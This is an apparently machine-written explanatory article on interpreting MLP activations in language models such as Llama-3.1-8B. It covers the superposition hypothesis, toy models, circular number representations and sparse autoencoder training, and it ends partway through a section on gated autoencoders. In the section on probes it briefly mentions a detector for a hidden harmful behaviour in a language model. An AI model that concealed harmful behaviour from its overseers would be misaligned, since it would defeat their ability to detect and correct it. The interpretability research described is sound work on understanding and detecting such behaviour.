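# Finding features associated with correct answers in MLP activations: sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation

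## What an MLP layer computes and where it can be read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Most current ones are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes MLP layers as the part of the model that often transforms features and retrieves facts.

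MLP activations are an obvious place to look when a model gets some questions right and others wrong. If a model answers 1,000 exam questions and gets 700 right, researchers can record the activations inside an MLP layer on every question and look for components associated with the right answers.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers try to split the activations into features, which are directions that each stand for one property of the text or of the coming output. Neurons respond this way perhaps because the model packs more features than it has dimensions into overlapping directions (superposition). One method for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Another is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller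 matrices without negative entries. With either method, the features found depend on which activations are used as input.

### From tokens to logits

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose weights Meta has published, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which has 4,096 entries. Every attention layer and every MLP layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the running total at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Papers usually count one attention layer and the MLP layer after it as a single numbered layer, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32. So at any position:

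residual stream after layer 10 = embedding + attention outputs of layers 1 to 10 + MLP outputs of layers 1 to 10

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the token with the highest logit as the model's answer.

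Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each vector that a layer adds to the residual stream contributes separately to the logits. However, transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the unembedding (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations, as do Barez and colleagues, who argue that for a fixed input it mostly multiplies all contributions by the same factor. An MLP layer can also change the answer indirectly, because later layers take its output as part of their input. Adding up direct contributions to the logits misses this effect.

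### The MLP output as a sum over neurons

In its simplest form an MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write it as

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h)

where h is the vector that enters the layer at one token position. Each row of W_K belongs to one neuron. The layer takes the dot product of h with row k_i, which measures how far h points in that neuron's input direction, and applies the nonlinear function σ to the result. The outcome is the neuron's activation, a_i = σ(k_i · h). The list of all these values, a, makes up the MLP hidden activations.

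The layer then multiplies a by the output matrix W_V. A matrix times a vector is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, with the entries of the vector as the weights. If v_i stands for column i of W_V, then

MLP(h) = W_V a = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … = Σ a_i v_i

For example, a toy layer has three neurons and a two-dimensional output. Its output vectors are v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 2) and v_3 = (1, −1), and the neurons' activations on some token are 2, 0 and 0.5. Neuron 1 contributes (2, 0), neuron 2 contributes nothing, and neuron 3 contributes (0.5, −0.5), so the layer adds (2.5, −0.5) to the residual stream. On another token the activations would differ, but the output vectors would stay the same because they are fixed after training.

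Some models add a constant bias vector at the end, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it in the formula. The equations here omit the bias because it is the same for every token and so cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The sum has an older reading as a memory. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), the vectors k_i are keys, which the input matches to a greater or lesser degree, and the vectors v_i are the values stored under them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what each term does to the prediction. Let e_w be the row of the unembedding matrix for token w. Neuron i then changes the logit of w directly by

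a_i × (e_w · v_i)

The factor in brackets depends only on the model's weights, so one can compute it for the whole vocabulary and rank the tokens that a neuron promotes without running the model on any text. The activation a_i determines how strong the neuron's effect is for a given input, and also its direction if a_i can be negative.

Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns among the 30 tokens that each neuron's output vector promoted most. One vector in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens. Across 120 sampled GPT-2 vectors, the students could assign 36.7% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors. For the output of a whole layer the figure was 11.8%, leaving out concepts that consisted of punctuation and very common words. Single neurons are therefore easier to understand than the whole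 output, but nearly two thirds of their top tokens still fitted no concept that the students could name. The task is hard without context, though, and Geva and colleagues think the 36.7% figure is too low.

### Gating

Most recent models compute the activations differently. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers in which each neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the two resulting numbers together. In the version called SwiGLU, which Llama models use, the activation of neuron i is

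a_i = Swish(g_i · h) × (u_i · h)

where g_i is the gate vector, u_i is the linear input vector, and Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z. Swish is close to z for large positive z, close to zero for large negative z, and slightly negative in between. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to make room for the extra matrix, and the gated layers still predicted held-out text better: the log-perplexity, a measure of error, was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with the standard ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence".

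Gating changes only how the model arrives at a. The output matrix comes afterwards, as the formula for the full gated layer in Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, makes plain:

MLP(h) = W_out (σ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_in h))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and W_out is another name for W_V. Everything inside the outer brackets is a, so the layer's output is still Σ a_i v_i.

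The possible signs of the activations do change. A ReLU activation is zero or positive, and a GELU activation, as in GPT-2, can fall only to about −0.17. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. If g_i · h is 3 and u_i · h is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u_i · h is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

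Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation on a given token is therefore partly an accident of training. A neuron with a large negative activation has a large effect, so it is a mistake to treat it as switched off.

### Three places to read activations

Researchers can study what an MLP layer does on a question by recording values at three sites. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives their sizes for Llama-3.1-8B.

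| Site | What it holds at one token | Entries in Llama-3.1-8B | Can entries be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden activations | a, the neurons' values after the nonlinearity and gating | 14,336 | Yes with gating; slightly with GELU; never with ReLU |
| MLP output | W_V a, the vector that the layer adds | 4,096 | Yes |
| Residual stream after the layer | The embedding plus all outputs so far | 4,096 | Yes |

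The literature uses "activations" for all of these, which makes them easy to confuse, but they hold different information. W_V maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so it sends at least 10,240 independent directions in the hidden activations to zero. Two quite different patterns of neurons can therefore give the same MLP output, so a unique pattern can't be recovered from the output. Multiplying a pattern found in the hidden activations by W_V gives the corresponding direction in the output, a step Shafran and colleagues use in their method.

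An MLP layer affects the rest of the model only through its output. A difference between right and wrong answers that appears in the hidden activations but vanishes after multiplication by W_V cannot have affected the answer through that layer. The residual stream mixes the layer's output with everything that earlier layers added, so a feature that researchers find there may come entirely from those earlier layers.

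The sites also differ in whether their individual entries are natural units. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. A single entry of the residual stream is therefore no more natural a unit than any other direction, and neither is a single entry of the MLP output. In the hidden activations, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which ties the computation to the individual neurons.

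Arora and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much higher the logit was for the verb that agreed ("are") than for the one that did not ("is"). They then looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve this difference when they replaced all other units of the same kind with their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller for hidden activations than for MLP output entries. With a better method of ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. That figure may not carry over to exam questions, because subject-verb agreement is much simpler and the sentences followed fixed templates. The advantage of hidden activations over raw output entries is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the nonlinearity that every MLP layer has.

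The last column of the table determines which factorisation can be used. Ordinary NMF requires data without negative entries, so it can be applied directly to the hidden activations of a ReLU model but not to any of the three sites in Llama-3.1-8B. Shafran and colleagues therefore used semi-NMF, a variant that allows negative entries in the features but not in the coefficients, which measure how strongly each feature is present in a token.

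One could instead set every negative value to zero and run ordinary NMF on what remains, but that would discard information the model uses. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of the negative activations in 2% of a model's neurons, selected for their unusual activation patterns, raised its perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Setting those negative values to zero did less harm. An average neuron may well matter less, but the result is a reason to check before assuming that the negative values are noise.

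### Right and wrong answers as data

To find features associated with correct answers, researchers first build a table with one row per exam question. Each row holds the model's activations at a chosen site and token position, such as the hidden activations at the last token before the answer, and a label for whether the model answered correctly. Researchers then use a sparse autoencoder or non-negative matrix factorisation to turn the activations into features, and look for answer-correlated features, whose activation differs statistically between the questions the model answered correctly and the rest.

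A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use that information.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that reached an AUROC above 0.99 for a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. The two groups of activations may have been so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so a high AUROC for one direction does not show that it separates the groups better than other directions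 would.

F1 applies to yes-or-no predictions. It is the harmonic mean of precision (of the answers predicted to be correct, the share that are) and recall (of the correct answers, the share that the classifier identifies). Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common correct answers are. In the example of 700 correct answers out of 1,000, a classifier that labels every answer correct has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1, an F1 of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.5.

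These measures all assess how well a feature predicts correct answers. To find out whether it influences the answer, researchers have to change the feature and run the model again. Steering does this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. If the output shifts, that is evidence of causal influence, although the added vector may also disturb other features.

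Ablation means removing a feature or a neuron. Researchers can set its activation to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or subtract the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction. Setting it to zero is simplest, but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If the answers get worse, the feature contributed to them. Even if they don't, the model may still use the feature, because another part of the network can carry the same information.

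## Why an MLP's output may be a sum of superposed features

An MLP layer's output is exactly a sum over its neurons, but the sum has many terms, and it is hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

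Many researchers suspect that the layer's activations are also a much shorter sum, in which each term stands for one property of the text. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector x on a given token as

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i (a vector of length 1), and f_i is how strongly that feature is active on the token. Unlike the sum over neurons, this is a hypothesis. There are endlessly many ways to write a vector as a sum of other vectors, so the equation has content only if few of the f_i are above zero on any token and the features mean something.

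Bricken and colleagues applied the equation to MLP hidden activations. If it holds there, it also holds for the MLP output, because the output matrix acts on each term separately and turns f_i d_i into f_i (W_V d_i). The output has only 4,096 dimensions, so even if each of Llama's 14,336 neurons stood for exactly one property, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another.

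### What the hypothesis assumes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind the superposition hypothesis. The reasoning has four premises, and each could be false while the others are true.

Features are directions in activation space. A property such as "this text is in French" has a fixed direction, and the more strongly the property is present, the further the activations lie along it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this claim, that it holds for all concepts, from a weak version, that it holds for only some. The success of linear probes and of steering along single directions supports the weak version. Another reason to expect it is that a neuron starts by taking a dot product with its input, so it can detect a property that lies along a direction in a single step. Detecting a property represented in another format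 would generally take several layers.

Features combine by addition. If a text is a legal document in French, its activation vector contains the French vector plus the legal vector, and neither changes the direction of the other.

Few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music.

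The last premise is that there are more useful features than dimensions. The people, places and words that Llama-3.1-8B can tell apart far outnumber the 4,096 dimensions of its residual stream.

If all four premises hold, some feature directions must overlap, since a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. The dot product of the MLP's output with one feature's direction then includes a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This error is called interference, and the hypothesis depends on it staying small.

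### Three features in a plane

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates interference with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions, d_1, d_2 and d_3, are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read off a feature's strength, one takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

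Suppose only feature 2 is active, with strength 2. The activation vector is 2d_2 and the three dot products are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, the exact strengths of the three features.

Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, so the activation vector is d_1 + d_2. The dot product for feature 1 is 0.5, because feature 1 contributes 1 and feature 2 contributes −0.5. The dot product for feature 2 is also 0.5, and for feature 3 it is −1. After the ReLU, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear active but at half their true strength. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel out and the activation vector is zero. It is also zero when no feature is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

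A better method could correct the error when two features are active. If at most two features are active and none has a negative strength, the only way to produce d_1 + d_2 is for d_1 and d_2 to each have a strength of 1. Compressed sensing is the mathematics of finding such sparse solutions.

The choice of probe also matters. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that the activation is f_1 − f_2. If each feature is independently on 5% of the time and off otherwise, a ReLU probe recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear probe recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

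### Why many directions fit

Two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane they usually overlap a lot. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions is a sum of n small terms, about half positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√n, or about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

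Large overlaps between random directions become extremely rare as the number of dimensions, n, grows. The chance that two directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2), so we can draw roughly e^(nε²/4) of them before expecting any pair to exceed ε. With n = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and more than 10^17 for ε = 0.2.

There is also a limit in the other direction, called the Welch bound. As Shi and colleagues give it, if d unit vectors share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

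√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

This is 0.5 for three vectors in a plane, so no arrangement is better than spacing them 120 degrees apart. It is only 0.013 for 14,336 vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

However, small overlaps add up. If 50 other features are active with strength 1 and point in random directions, their combined interference with a reading is typically about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. With 1,000 active features it is about 0.5, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature of strength 1 is present. The hypothesis therefore depends on sparsity as well as many dimensions.

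The number of dimensions needed depends on how the features are read out. Suppose that k out of d features are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map must work for every such combination, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly as fast as k². Methods that search for a sparse solution need only about k log(d/k) dimensions, if the feature directions are suitable. A neural network probably can't run such a search within one layer, so the model itself may need more dimensions than this to use the features.

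### What small networks learn

To find out whether training actually produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that had to compress a list of features and then restore it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the true strengths of n features, and h has m dimensions, with m smaller than n. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Each feature is zero with some probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

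In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When all features were always active, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

The difference comes from how interference affects the loss. Representing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature but interferes with others. Without a ReLU, this interference raises the loss equally whether the overlap is positive or negative. With a ReLU, negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, as in the three-direction example, and a negative bias b can also remove the interference from small positive overlaps. When features are sparser, they are less often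 active together, so superposition is more beneficial.

The arrangement of features changed abruptly as Elhage and colleagues varied the features' sparsity and importance. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed geometric figures such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their toy model.

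Two other experiments are closer to the problem of interpreting MLP layers. In one, the researchers also applied a ReLU to h, which turns its entries into neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When each feature was active only 5 to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. A real layer could therefore contain both kinds of neuron, depending on how often its features are active.

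In the other experiment, some features always occurred together. The network tended to put these at right angles to each other. If it had too few dimensions for this, it merged a pair, a and b, into the single direction (a + b)/√2. If language models do the same, a direction that looks like one feature could combine two properties that usually go together, such as a question being easy and being short.

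The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues built two of the premises into the data by making the features sparse and more numerous than the dimensions. The experiments don't establish whether real text gives a language model such features, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Evidence from language models

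We would expect polysemantic neurons if language models use superposition, but they can have other causes. If a model represents two features in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found that random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

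Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss than a monosemantic one, without any superposition. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

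Better evidence comes from properties that no single neuron captures. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues studied how early layers of language models respond to compound words. Individual neurons responded to a compound but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, however, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. This fits superposition, although Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

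Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description. A convenient description may be enough to predict correct answers, but it would not explain how the model arrives at them.

### Computing in superposition

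The toy networks above only stored and recovered features. An MLP layer also has to compute new ones, for instance by combining "this is about chemistry" with "this asks for a quantity".

Universal-AND is a standard test problem for this. *Compressed Computation* (2025) defines it with m inputs, each 0 or 1, of which at most s are 1 at once. A one-layer MLP must compute neuron activations from which a linear map can read off, for every pair of inputs, whether both are 1. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution needs one neuron for each pair.

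*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) has a solution that shares neurons between pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires if at least two of them are 1. For example, a neuron connected to inputs 3, 8 and 15 can compute

ReLU(x_3 + x_8 + x_15 − 1)

which is 0 if only one of the three is on and 1 if two are. To find out whether inputs 3 and 8 are both on, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If both are on, every neuron in this group fires. If inputs 3 and 40 are on instead, only the neurons in the group that also happen to connect to input 40 fire, so the average stays low. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as m^(2/3), while the number of pairs grows as m².

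These results describe what happens as m becomes very large, and the savings may not appear in networks of realistic size. One version of the bound contains a factor that Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Computing features also takes more neurons than storing them. The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, m. But Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit that a network of fixed depth and precision can compute at most about m²/log m ANDs if it must be possible to set it up for any chosen list of them. A network specialised for one list may exceed this limit.

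Even if an efficient solution exists, training may not find it. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons, and it learned to share neurons between features. Shi and colleagues recount a later case in which Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage vanished without it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean task with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. It learned to share neurons only when they penalised large errors more heavily. With a fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons,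 and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

Shi and colleagues note that the ANDs of all pairs of inputs can be read from suitable MLPs with random weights. So if a probe on an MLP's hidden activations detects a combination of properties, this does not show that the model learned to compute that combination.

### MLPs built to store facts

Answering exam questions often depends on recalling facts, and researchers have found ways to write facts into an MLP directly. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key (for "France") and a value (for "Paris"). The MLP stores the fact if, given the key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

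In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues describe an MLP whose first part turns each key into a short code, which a linear map then expands into the value. For F facts the code needs only about log F numbers, because a great many nearly perpendicular directions fit into few dimensions.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, found a simpler recipe that needs no training at all. They fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers and calculate the output matrix B from the facts:

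MLP(x) = B φ(x), where φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx) and B = (1/F) Σ v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

Here k_i is a key, v_i is the value that belongs to it, and ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying this out for an input q gives

MLP(q) = (1/F) Σ v_i (φ(k_i) · φ(q))

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input q. For random A and G, the weight on value i is on average proportional to (k_i · q)². If a key's dot product with the input is 0.1, its value gets on average 1% of the weight of an exact match, so the value whose key matches the input dominates the sum.

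In this MLP, the output is a sum of superposed features, and its random neurons have no individual meaning. The number of parameters grows as F log F, which is the best possible rate because it takes log F bits to pick one of F values. Networks trained in the usual way were still 6 to 10 times more efficient. Inside a transformer, the MLP receives a noisy version of the key. Garcia and colleagues calculate that retrieval works if the noise stays below about √(d/(F log F)), where d is the length of the key, so storing more facts leaves less tolerance for noise.

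These constructions show that MLPs can store facts in superposition, but not that language models do so. Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and make other changes before their transformers used the MLPs reliably, and Garcia and colleagues list fact storage in pretrained models as an open question. Trained models may also rely more on particular neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.

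### Numbers on circles

Numbers are hard to reconcile with the premise that features are directions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama-3.1-8B represents a number as positions on several circles, each for the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10 and position 17 on the circle for 100.

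A circle needs two dimensions. On the circle for 10, the number n has the coordinates cos(36° × n) and sin(36° × n). A single direction can't keep the ten positions apart in the way the hypothesis requires. Along the first axis, for example, 1 and 9 both give 0.81, so the strength of that direction doesn't determine which number is present. The circle isn't sparse either, because every number is equally far from its centre.

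The model computes with these circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Layer 18 does the addition separately for each circle. For 8 + 6, the circle for 2 gives 0, the circle for 5 gives 4 and the circle for 10 gives 4. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, with separate groups for the different circles. The same neurons do the addition in other tasks.

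Goodfire's researchers tested whether the circles affect the answer by moving the activations around all the circles at once, and the model's predicted month changed accordingly. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B brings the representations closer to perfect circles.

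Defenders of the hypothesis have several replies, one of which is to allow features with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of days and months. It proposes a version of superposition in which a feature can be a small subspace, such as the plane of a circle, and activations are still sparse sums of features.

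Another reply is that the two coordinates of a circle are themselves directions. Elhage and colleagues remark that non-linear representations can be seen as linear ones "with more exotic features". Redefining the features has worked before. Li and colleagues trained a model on the board game Othello and found that linear probes could not predict the colour of the pieces well. Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes worked if they were trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of black from white. But if researchers may always redefine the features, it becomes hard to say what would count against the hypothesis.

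Shi and colleagues mention a third possibility, which is that circles arise when a layer compresses many correlated one-dimensional features.

The revised version with multi-dimensional features seems the most natural reading of the addition circuit, and it keeps the premise that features add. But methods that look for one direction at a time may split a circle into several pieces, each covering a few numbers, and no single piece would show how the model adds.

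### Do features only add?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) disputes the premise that features add. It argues that activations also encode how features combine, which a plain sum misses. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

To test the idea, Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second component to predict the part of the activations that the autoencoder had missed. The second component had a linear part, which adds a fixed contribution for each feature, and a non-linear part, which depends on products of pairs of features. Together, the two parts reduced the error by 23%. Training the autoencoder and the second component at the same time reduced it by 41%.

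Most of this gain is consistent with the hypothesis. In the first experiment, 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part, which has the same form as the sum of features that Claflin criticises. A better autoencoder might have captured this part, as Claflin acknowledges for some of the feature combinations. The remaining 4.5% came from the non-linear part, the only part that a sum of the same features could not represent.

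Claflin also changed the strength of one of the combined features and found that its effect on formal and emotional words was not additive (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence because Claflin had picked that feature out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same two properties.

The hypothesis also allows features to interact more than the birthday example suggests. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from features to activations is linear, and that the features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text. An MLP layer can detect "surprise" and "birthday" together, much as the networks above compute ANDs, and add a new direction for "happy surprise" as one more feature in the sum.

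## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

If activations are sparse sums of features, finding the features means solving jointly for their directions, which are the same for every token, and their strengths, which vary by token. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. Older methods search for the best strengths separately for each activation vector, which Barez and colleagues note is too slow for modern language models. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a function that estimates the strengths in a single pass.

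Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders partly for their speed. They also worried that a more thorough search could find features that the language model cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder computes its latents much as an MLP layer computes its neurons, so the two should be about equally good at extracting features.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the activation vector at one token. The autoencoder has m latents, usually several times as many as x has entries. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and decoder are

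f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns x into a list f of non-negative latent activations, and the decoder rebuilds x from f. Column i of W_d is d_i, the decoder direction of latent i, so the second line equals x̂ = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …, the sum that the superposition hypothesis proposes. The decoder directions can have negative entries, so the method works at all three reading sites, even in gated models.

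Training looks for the weights that minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

on average over many tokens. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which makes every active latent cost something, and λ sets the price. Without the penalty the autoencoder could simply copy its input: two latents for each entry of x, one for positive values and one for negative, would rebuild x perfectly and reveal nothing.

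Bricken and colleagues also force every decoder direction to have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the latent activations and double the length of the directions, which would halve the penalty without making the activations sparser.

### One training step

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and save its activations at the chosen site. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them, so that every batch mixed many different texts. A training step then goes as follows:

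1. Take a batch of saved activation vectors (8,192 in their study).
2. Compute the latent activations with the encoder and the reconstructions with the decoder.
3. Compute the loss, averaged over the batch.
4. Calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. Rescale the decoder directions to length 1.

They repeated this a million times without changing the language model's weights. The training used no labels, so nothing in it favoured features associated with correct answers.

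A small example shows what the loss rewards. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents with decoder directions d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, the biases are zero and λ is 0.4. For the activation vector x = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The reconstruction is then (2.4, 3.2), which is twice x. The squared error is 4 and the penalty is 0.4 × (1.2 + 1.6 + 2) = 1.92, so the loss is 5.92.

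The slope of the loss with respect to latent i is λ − 2 d_i · (x − x̂), which comes to 2.8, 3.6 and 4.4 for the three latents. All the slopes are positive, so the step changes the encoder to make all three activations smaller. Many combinations of latents would rebuild x exactly. Using latents 1 and 2 gives a penalty of 0.4 × (1.2 + 1.6) = 1.12, while using latent 3 alone gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, the lowest of any exact combination. The L1 penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to describe x with one latent that fits well rather than two that fit partly.

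When a latent is inactive on a token, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and its ReLU has a slope of zero, so its weights get no gradient from that token. This is a problem if the latent is inactive on every token, because its weights then get no gradient at all.

### Shrinkage

In the example, x is exactly 2d_3, so one would expect the best activation for latent 3 to be 2. With only latent 3 active, at strength f, the loss is

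(2 − f)² + 0.4f

Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives −2(2 − f) + 0.4 = 0, so f = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 for the exact reconstruction. The autoencoder lowers its loss by underestimating the feature, an effect called shrinkage.

Shrinkage harms weak features most. If a single latent has true strength a, its best activation is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 10 shrinks by 2%, a feature of strength 0.5 shrinks by 40%, and a feature weaker than 0.2 disappears.

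Multiplying the activations by a constant afterwards does not fully correct this shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues present evidence in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty also pushes the encoder and decoder towards worse directions. In their tests on the neurons of a one-layer model, shrinkage worsened as λ increased.

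### Other ways to enforce sparsity

The encoder determines which features are present and estimates how strong they are. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, so the gated autoencoder that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed computes a separate gate value and strength for each latent. The latent is active only if its gate value is positive, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

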